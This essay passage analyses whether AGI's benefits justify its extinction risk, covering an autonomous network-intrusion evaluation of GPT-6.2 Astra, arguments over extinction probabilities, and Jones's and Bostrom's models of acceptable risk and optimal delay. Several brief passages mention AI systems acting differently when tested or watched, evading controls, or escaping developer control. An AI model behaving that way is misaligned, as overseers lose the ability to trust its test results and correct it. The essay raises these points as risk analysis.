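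OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

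Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model can do the task. If its true success rate were 78%, it would manage this only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably higher. But that rate applies to a single network under the test's conditions. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

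Results can also change with the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but could not break into fully hardened targets. It succeeded at 100% of the simulated network attack tasks and 52% of the evasion tasks. An attack that works on an unguarded network might therefore fail on a monitored one.

The Zero Energy result would raise the estimate for the break-in, the third step in the chain above. It provides little evidence about whether criminals can get the model without its safeguards, whether they would attack a power company, or how many people would die. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Failing a test would be weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing would be that it has one, since the model might succeed with better tools or behave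 differently because it detects that it is being tested.

Evidence about intent and use has to come from real attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a 2025 spying campaign. In early November 2026, British officials reported a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the country's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which used new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using cheap, widely available tools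 on organisations that had neglected basic security, which a test of the strongest model on a well-secured network would not have predicted.

### The case against using extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction. Their argument has seven premises:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject. Anyone who offers it a probability must therefore explain where the number came from.
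2. A forecaster can justify a probability only from past cases, from a reliable theory, or from personal judgement.
3. No past cases are close enough. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
4. No theory is good enough. Asteroids obey known physics, but the danger from AI depends on future technology and on how governments respond.
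5. Personal judgement without either is guesswork. The tournament estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and the reasons forecasters gave resemble ordinary speculation.
6. A good track record on other questions does not show that a forecaster is good at estimating very rare events.
7. The estimates are probably too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people worried about extinction are drawn to forecasting, and averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias the forecasters share.

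They conclude that governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk is high, such as restricting AI development. They prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

The sixth premise rests on a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so she assigns 1% to events whose real chance is one in a million. Their forecasts differ only on very unlikely events, where the exaggeration hardly affects her score. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So even an excellent record could not show whether a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% was thousands of times too high.

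The seventh premise is less secure, because people who find AI frightening may also avoid working on it, and those who do work on it often have careers and shares that depend on its success. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. Much of their conclusion depends on that choice. People whom AGI might kill could equally say that its developers owe them a justification for the danger.

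### Why policy still relies on an estimate

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that all policymakers rely on some estimate, whether or not they state it. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that calling a risk "negligible" is itself a forecast, though a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction also has no reference class.

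We can sometimes infer a risk estimate from a decision, even if nobody wrote the estimate down. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a safety programme that would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. If its only reason is that the programme isn't worth the money, it must think the chance of disaster is below 0.02%, because at 0.02% the programme would prevent $1 billion of expected damage. If it refused because the programme violated people's rights, we couldn't infer its estimate from the refusal.

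Explicit numbers also make it easier to find mistakes that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. In one of Hickman's examples, someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction afterwards is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

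The podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (Doom Debates, 2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and so allows one for a unique event. This misses their point, because they accept that people can assign such probabilities and object only to using these particular ones to justify public policy.

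Hickman's better evidence is a Metaculus forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. This shows that forecasters can usefully update on an event with few close precedents. But they could watch troops gather at a border and learned within weeks whether they were right, and no estimate of extinction by 2100 has had a comparable test.

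The reply shows that governments can't avoid estimates, but it doesn't make the existing ones accurate. A government can reasonably use a range such as 0.38% to 3% to check whether a policy makes sense at both ends. It has much less reason to adopt a policy that makes sense at 3% but not at 2%. Some decision rules don't use probabilities at all.

### Many small gains and one possible catastrophe

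Researchers can correct mistakes about the benefits of AI by running another trial. When trials of AI tutors disagreed, for example, researchers could compare how people had used the tutors. They can't correct an estimate of extinction risk this way, because extinction would happen at most once and leave nobody to revise the estimate.

A run of safe releases is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each release of a powerful new system had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, 20 releases would still all go well 82% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, they would all go well 98% of the time. Twenty safe releases therefore barely help to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. It would take about 300 safe releases to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%, assuming the systems were all equally dangerous. In practice each new system is more capable than the last, so the earlier ones are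 a poor guide to its risk.

Smaller accidents are more informative. When an AI agent evades its controls and is caught, developers learn of a weakness they can fix. But near misses are better evidence of how such failures begin than of how often one would go on to kill everyone.

The largest benefits are uncertain for many of the same reasons. No past case shows how likely AGI is to abolish ageing, or to speed up biology as much as Amodei forecasts. Anyone who dismisses a 3% chance of extinction as guesswork should be equally sceptical of that forecast. But underestimating the risks may be harder to correct than overestimating the benefits. If AGI produces fewer cures than people hoped, they will notice and can change course, but they may not get that chance if it is more dangerous than they thought.

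Real risk estimates are far less precise than those in the invented case of the developer with three options, where everyone knew that waiting two years would cut the risk of killing everyone from 4% to 2%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so a real developer could spend two years on safety work and still be unable to show that it had halved the risk.

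## How much risk a given benefit could justify

We can calculate how large a risk would have to be before a given benefit stopped being worth it, even when nobody can measure the risk precisely. The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). It compares faster economic growth with the chance of extinction by expressing both in years of consumption, where one year is an average person's annual spending on goods and services.

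### Putting a price on a year of life

Economists work out the value of a statistical life from what people pay, or demand in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US government agencies use a figure of about $10 million when they write safety rules.

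Jones spreads this sum over the 40 years a 40-year-old American might still live, which gives $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He writes this ratio as v(c) because it changes with consumption, c. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they will give up more dollars for an extra year of life.

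How quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person grows richer depends on her risk aversion, which economists measure with a coefficient. When her consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value to her if the coefficient is 1, three quarters if it is 2, and seven eighths if it is 3. Economists call the first case log utility, because well-being then rises with the logarithm of consumption.

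### Running a dangerous technology year by year

In Jones's first model, society can switch AI on and later switch it off for good. While it is on, consumption grows at a yearly rate g, and there is a probability δ each year that everyone dies. Once it is off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. A single planner chooses how long to run the AI to maximise everyone's expected well-being, with death counted as zero.

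One more year of AI raises consumption by g in every later year. It also brings a probability δ of losing all those later years, each of which is worth v(c) years of consumption. The planner should therefore continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and δ is 1%. If v(c) is 6, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner continues. But growth makes life more valuable, which raises v(c), and the planner stops once v(c) reaches 10 because the expected loss then equals the gain.

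With log utility, v(c) is 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, which means consumption is about 55 times today's. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^−0.4, or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

With a coefficient of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

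| Coefficient of risk aversion | Consumption at the stop, as a multiple of today's | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, the expected loss in the first year is already 2% × 6 = 12% of a year's consumption, against a gain of 10%, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the coefficient. The planner switches it on only if δ is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. With log utility, the planner would run the AI for 40 years at a yearly risk of 1%, for less than seven years at 1.5%, and not at all at 1.7%. No existing method can distinguish between these risks. Jones describes his own values for δ as "completely made up".

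The growth rate matters just as much. At a yearly risk of 1%, AI has to deliver growth above 6% to be worth starting. Jones has since argued that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the whole economy. The dangers may come before AI can do those tasks, since a criminal could do great harm with AI that is superhuman only at software, for example by hacking a virology laboratory. If Jones is right, there could be a period when the risk (δ) is substantial and growth (g) is still small, and under his rule the AI would not be worth using then.

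### A single gamble

Jones's second model uses a one-time risk instead of a yearly one. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does. If it adopts AI, everyone might die immediately, but if they survive, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. The model gives the highest risk at which adopting AI is still the better choice, which we can compare with forecasters' estimates.

| Coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
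|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 4.9% figure comes from adding up well-being over all future years. With a coefficient of 2, a year's well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1, so well-being today is 6. Each year counts 2% less than the one before, 1% because of a discount rate adjusted for births and 1% because people die. The total is 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth. If the chance of survival is 95.1%, the expected total with AI is 95.1% of 341.7, which is also 325, so the break-even risk is 4.9%.

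Under the same formula, even infinite consumption adds little, because a year's well-being can't exceed 7 however large c becomes, and an average American already has 6. Ordinary 2% growth would provide much of the remaining 1 anyway. Infinite consumption raises total well-being to 350, which justifies a risk of 7.1%.

At a coefficient of 1 or below, well-being has no upper limit. Infinite consumption is then infinitely good, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists prefer coefficients above 1.

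In a post also titled *'The AI Dilemma'*, Tom Houlden (2024) passes on another objection, from the economist Philip Trammell, which concerns the upper limit. A person with unlimited money today can live better than someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago, because she can buy medicines and electronics that didn't exist then. If AI keeps inventing new kinds of goods, the limit could rise, and the benefit of growth would be larger than in Jones's figures.

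### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving mortality could justify far more risk than infinite wealth could. In the model, people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI might lower the rate to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years.

Because each future year counts 2% less than the one before, the years ahead add up to 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years at full weight. Halving mortality cuts the yearly loss to 1.5% and raises the total to 66.7 years. A 75% chance of 66.7 years is worth as much as 50 certain years, so the longer lives alone justify a 25% risk of extinction. Growth adds a few more percentage points. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does, so high risk aversion barely lowers the acceptable risk. Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence depends heavily on the same effect.

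Even if AI cut mortality by only a tenth, the acceptable risk under Jones's formula would rise from 4.9% to 9.7% at a coefficient of 2.

With a coefficient of 3 and no medical benefit, the cutoff is 1.9%. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, so a planner who believed the superforecasters would adopt AI and one who believed the experts would not. If AI halved mortality, both would adopt it, and so would a planner who put the risk at 12%. Whether AGI would greatly lengthen lives may therefore matter more than which group of forecasters is right, and no trial has yet tested whether it would.

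Discounting the future less has opposite effects in the two cases. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, a lower discount rate makes the planner more cautious, because a longer future is at stake while the gain remains limited. When Jones lowers the birth-adjusted discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a coefficient of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at a coefficient of 3. As the weight on the future grows, the cutoff approaches zero.

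If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff to about 91% at both coefficients, largely because the birth rate stays the same while deaths fall. The population then grows faster for ever, and the planner counts all the additional people. In a simpler example, Jones holds the number of births constant and doubles every lifespan. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount the future accepts a risk of up to 50%.

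Someone who takes the person-affecting view has no reason to accept a 91% risk, since most of the benefit goes to people who don't yet exist. Even on the impersonal view, the result depends on how much each additional person counts. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) assumed that AI would raise annual population growth from 1% to 2%. The acceptable risk was 52% if every additional person counted fully, but 8% if additional people counted for much less as the population grew.

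### One planner and many developers

Jones's planner acts for everyone, whereas companies and governments act mostly for themselves. Suppose a release would earn a company's 1,000 owners $10 billion and carry a 0.01% chance of extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, the cost of that risk is $1,000 per person. This comes to $1 million for all the owners, so they have a strong reason to go ahead, but $340 billion for 340 million Americans.

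*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a similar gap among investors. Each investor treats the shared risk as fixed when deciding how much AI capacity to install, even though their combined decisions raise it. Under the model's conditions, a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a planner waits to release a system until society's expected gain exceeds its expected damage. Competing developers release sooner, and those who worry most about a rival's poor safety have the strongest reason to hurry. So Jones's cutoffs can't predict what competing companies will do. A company could accept his whole argument and still release a system whose risk exceeds his cutoff, because it expects a more reckless rival to do so first.

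Choosing a level of risk aversion also means choosing whose attitudes count. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the decision, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks. If these decision-makers have a risk aversion coefficient close to 1 and most people have one of 2, the decision-makers would accept a 35% chance of extinction for 10% growth, while most people would accept a chance of about 5%.

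### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are the same to a person who cares only about her own survival, because she has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people would disagree and might want lower cutoffs.

The equivalence also holds for his planner, but only because of how the model handles births. Births are proportional to the number of people alive, so a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller permanently. A real population could recover within a few generations, after which the loss to the future would be small. Anyone who takes the impersonal view should therefore consider the chance of extinction worse, and set a lower limit on acceptable risk than Jones does.

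Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, describe the difference in terms of discounting. Suppose each person has a 1% yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes and humanity has a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. A selfish person discounts the future at about 1.1%, because she does not care which of the two risks kills her. A family whose births replace its deaths discounts at only 0.1%, because children can continue the family after an ordinary death but not after extinction.

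They also find that when extinction seems more likely, people have more reason to consume now and less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. This works against the more obvious effect, that a larger danger is more worth preventing.

Most people's first reaction is closer to Jones's assumption. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only 23% of British and 19% of American participants thought going from 80% dead to 100% was worse than going from no deaths to 80%.

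When the researchers reminded people that humanity could have a long future if it avoided extinction, the shares rose to 50% and 39%. When they added that this future would be far better than the present, the shares rose to 77% and 67%. Jones's model assumes a future of this kind, in which people keep getting richer for as long as humanity survives, but his assumption about extinction matches the answers people gave before they were asked to think about such a future.

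### What happens without AI, and what life is worth

In the first model, growth stops when society switches AI off, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden adds 2% growth without AI and lets the risk arrive over time. With a coefficient of 1.01, a 1% yearly risk and 10% growth with AI, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%. The change matters less when growth with AI is very fast.

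Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to a different assumption in models like Jones's, that a society without new technology is perfectly safe. Dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. If these carried a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction, a century of stagnation would bring an 18% chance of extinction. Faster development could lower the total risk by producing protective technologies sooner, or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. Growth would then involve no sacrifice of safety, up to some rate of development.

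This is a good reason to count existing dangers, but it supports building AGI only if AGI removes more risk than it adds. Growiec and Prettner think that is unlikely unless the system is guaranteed to be safe. They estimate that the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human well-being, is several orders of magnitude larger than the background risk AGI might remove.

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a far lower cutoff than Jones's. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year, its planner accepts a one-time extinction risk of only 0.28%, compared with 45% under log utility.

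Much of this gap comes from the value placed on life. Jones chooses his formula so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner don't match theirs to any observed value. They set well-being to zero at bare subsistence, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At a coefficient of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Keeping their growth and discount rates but using Jones's value of six would raise the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% cutoff is therefore weak evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out AGI.

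Jones doesn't claim that his models show whether to stop AI. They leave out safety research, which could reduce the risk, and the option of waiting for it to do so. In the invented case with three options, the 4% risk of releasing now is far below the cutoffs of 26.5% to 29% for AI that halves mortality, so a planner like Jones's would rather release the system than never release it. But the comparison doesn't show whether to release it now or in two years.

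### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, the next decision is how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) again values a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per person. It would be worth paying at most this much to remove the whole risk, and real safety work would remove only part of it.

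Jones bases his second argument on Covid. He puts the risk of death from the pandemic at roughly 0.3%, and Americans cut back their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of its output. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home also protected themselves directly, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research gets only a tiny share of the benefit. So although the pandemic showed that a country can bear such a cost, people might not choose to pay it to reduce the risk from AI.

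His full model also accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% of output a year. These figures count only people alive now.

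Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial risk, for example, varied from 0% to 2%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million.

| Assumptions | Average best spending, share of output | Runs that justify at least 1% | Runs that justify nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
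| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk as high as 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In a third of the runs in the first row, the best amount to spend is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. In the main case, the first dollar spent prevents roughly $3 of expected loss. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would prevent only about 30 cents of expected loss, so the best amount would be zero.

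The 65.1% is the share of Jones's assumed combinations in which spending 1% of output pays off. It would be the probability that such spending is justified only if his ranges described the real uncertainty, but he chose them for illustration. The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. One percent of American output is about $850 per person a year, or roughly $290 billion in total, and nobody has shown how much that money would reduce extinction risk. There is still a strong case for spending much more than the roughly $50 million that Growiec and Prettner cite for 2020, because early spending would also help to show what works.

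Many people would support spending large sums to reduce extinction risk, at least in principle. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 Americans for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median answer was that 11% of global income should go to reducing extinction risks of all kinds, and the median estimate of current spending was 2%. But when another 251 Americans had to rank eight public priorities, they placed preventing extinction behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

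## When waiting is worth its cost

Jones's cutoffs compare releasing AI with never releasing it. A developer who could release a system today can usually choose to make it safer first. In the invented case, waiting two years lowers the chance that the AI kills everyone from 4% to 2%, but people it would have saved die in the meantime.

### The two-year wait in numbers

The wait results in about 62 million deaths, but lowering the risk by two percentage points prevents 2% × 8 billion = 160 million expected deaths. Waiting therefore saves a net total of about 98 million expected lives.

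Each year of waiting means 31 million more deaths, or 0.39% of 8 billion people. Waiting another year is worth it only if safety work cuts the risk by more than about 0.39 percentage points in that time. If a third year would lower the risk only from 2% to 1.7%, the developer should stop waiting.

Never releasing the system avoids the danger altogether but gives up the benefit for good. A release in two years causes 160 million expected deaths and then saves about 30 million lives a year, so the lives saved exceed the expected deaths a little more than five years after the release.

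Suppose we count life-years instead of lives, and people have 40 years left on average. Cutting the risk by two points then saves 160 million × 40 = 6.4 billion life-years. Waiting loses 1.24 billion life-years if the release would have given each person it saved another 20 years, but only 62 million if it would have given them one. The break-even point falls from 0.39 points a year to 0.19 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, which strengthens the case for waiting.

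The prospect of very long lives weakens the case for waiting. If a successful release ended almost all ordinary deaths and let people live for centuries, someone who died during the wait would lose the same future as someone killed by a failed release. The length of that future cancels out, and only the number of deaths matters. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.78% of the population, so a year of waiting would be worth it if it cut the risk by more than 0.78 percentage points, however long the new lives were. In the invented case, the risk falls by an average of one point a year, which is enough to justify waiting under each of these ways of counting the losses.

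### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom begins with a choice between releasing superintelligence immediately and never releasing it. Without it, he gives the average person alive today 40 more years. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the release kills everyone, releasing raises life expectancy when

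(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%.

The general formula also allows life to get better as well as longer. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful release, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Releasing raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the cutoff would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the cutoff would be 67%. The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people would have 1,400 years left.

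### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets safety research lower the risk by a fixed fraction each year. People should wait as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the chance of dying before the release. The best moment to release comes when the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk falls, expressed as a continuous rate (a fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105). Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400. His formula then gives these waiting times:

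| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to release | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 50% risk to 45%. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research makes steady, moderate progress. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast, because the work is soon done.

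Other assumptions change these dates by a few years. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the wait is 9.4 years. A 3% discount rate lengthens it to 11.3 years, because it discounts the distant centuries people might gain much more than the years they might soon lose. If life after the release is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Adding mild risk aversion about length of life, at a level Bostrom takes from studies in health economics, lengthens it to a little over eight years.

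The death rate matters more than any of these. Bostrom assumes everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a population of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough to be at little risk over the next few years, so the constant rate greatly overstates the harm of a short delay, though it understates the harm of the later years of a very long one.

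This difference changes how long to wait in the invented case. If the risk falls by the same fraction each year, it goes from 4% to 2.8%, then 2%, then 1.4%. None of these falls is large enough to justify a 2.5% chance of dying, so under Bostrom's figures it is best to release the system immediately. At the real death rate of 0.78%, the first two falls are worth waiting for but the third is not, so the same formula gives a wait of two years.

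A change in the death rate also changes the best date for AGI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without AGI. Waiting 50 years for safer AGI would then do about as much harm as waiting less than 10 years does now. The case for delay would be stronger if tools like those Aguirre favours could deliver such medicine, and weaker if systems just short of AGI made wars or pandemics more likely.

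### Pausing once AGI exists

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, when researchers can study the actual system instead of its predecessors and use its abilities in their own work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easiest problems. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before full release, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

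Suppose the finished system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Three months of work cut this to 10%, another year lowers it to 7%, and after that it falls by only a twentieth each year. The first three months are clearly worth it, and so is the following year, because a fall of three points exceeds even Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate. The year after that would lower the risk by just 0.35 points, which is less than the real death rate. The best pause is therefore 15 months, though the developer would then release a system that still has a 7% chance of killing everyone.

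Pausing late is hard to time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 445* that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife. Developers would have to recognize the right moment and still be able to stop. A late pause also does nothing about dangers that arise before it begins, and a company might lose control of a system before full release, while only its own staff use it.

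Bostrom doesn't think anyone should fix the launch date in advance. In his most detailed model, nobody knows whether the new system's risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. All seven are equally likely, so the average is 50%. Researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk.

Leaving aside any safety progress between tests, passing one such test lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would probably have failed. Three passes in a row lower it to 9%, and a single failure raises it to 80%. A developer who followed the tests could release the system early after several passes and keep working after a failure, while one who had set a date in advance would release it on that day whatever the results.

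The tests help only if the developer is willing to act on the results. Real tests are also less reliable than these, because nobody knows how the chance of failing a test relates to the chance of catastrophe. A capable system might also behave well only while researchers are watching, so the true risk after it passes three real tests could be far above 9%.

### Objections to counting only expected years of life

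Bostrom notes that the probability of everyone dying could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Like Jones's planner, his simple model therefore treats a 97% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 97% of humanity. In the model, killing 97% of people by lottery to give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years would also break even, though almost everyone would call it mass murder. Bostrom's gamble may be even worse, because the lottery would at least leave 240 million survivors.

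One reply is that 97% is only the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising. It doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable, and Bostrom writes that his models do not by themselves support any policy. Selecting people to kill also differs morally from letting everyone face the same danger, and the lottery would leave far greater inequality between winners and losers.

These replies weaken the comparison with murder, but the problem remains in the more detailed models. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula still favours release at a risk of 19%. By the same equivalence, this is like giving up the lives of 1.5 billion people so that everyone else can live much longer.

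The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he argues that most ordinary people would reject outright the offer of a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse. He has no survey to support this, but parents would plausibly hesitate to risk their children's lives.

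Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. Grandparents may want AGI released later for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want it released earlier for the sake of their grandparents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only people alive now. Someone can also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. In the example with a starting risk of 50%, waiting 9.4 years gives people now alive the highest life expectancy, about 910 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years. The risk would then be about 6%, compared with 19% after 9.4 years.

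It is hard to establish how much people care about the distant future. Governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over many decades, but they spend far more on people alive today. Häggström worries that policymakers will adopt Bostrom's conclusion and forget that it leaves out future people.

### The impersonal view

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he considered the lives of everyone who could ever exist. He estimated that if humanity could settle the galaxies around our own, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for each second of delay. This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

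In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that the size of the possible future is a reason to put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

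In the hypothetical case, a two-year delay gives humanity an extra 2% chance of having a future. If every year of that future is equally good, the delay is worthwhile as long as humanity would otherwise last more than 100 years.

Waiting also prolongs the existing dangers that Trammell and Aschenbrenner point to. If those dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that a safe superintelligence would remove, further delay makes sense only while it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years, and the risk at release is just under 1%. On the person-affecting view, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the risk at release is 19%.

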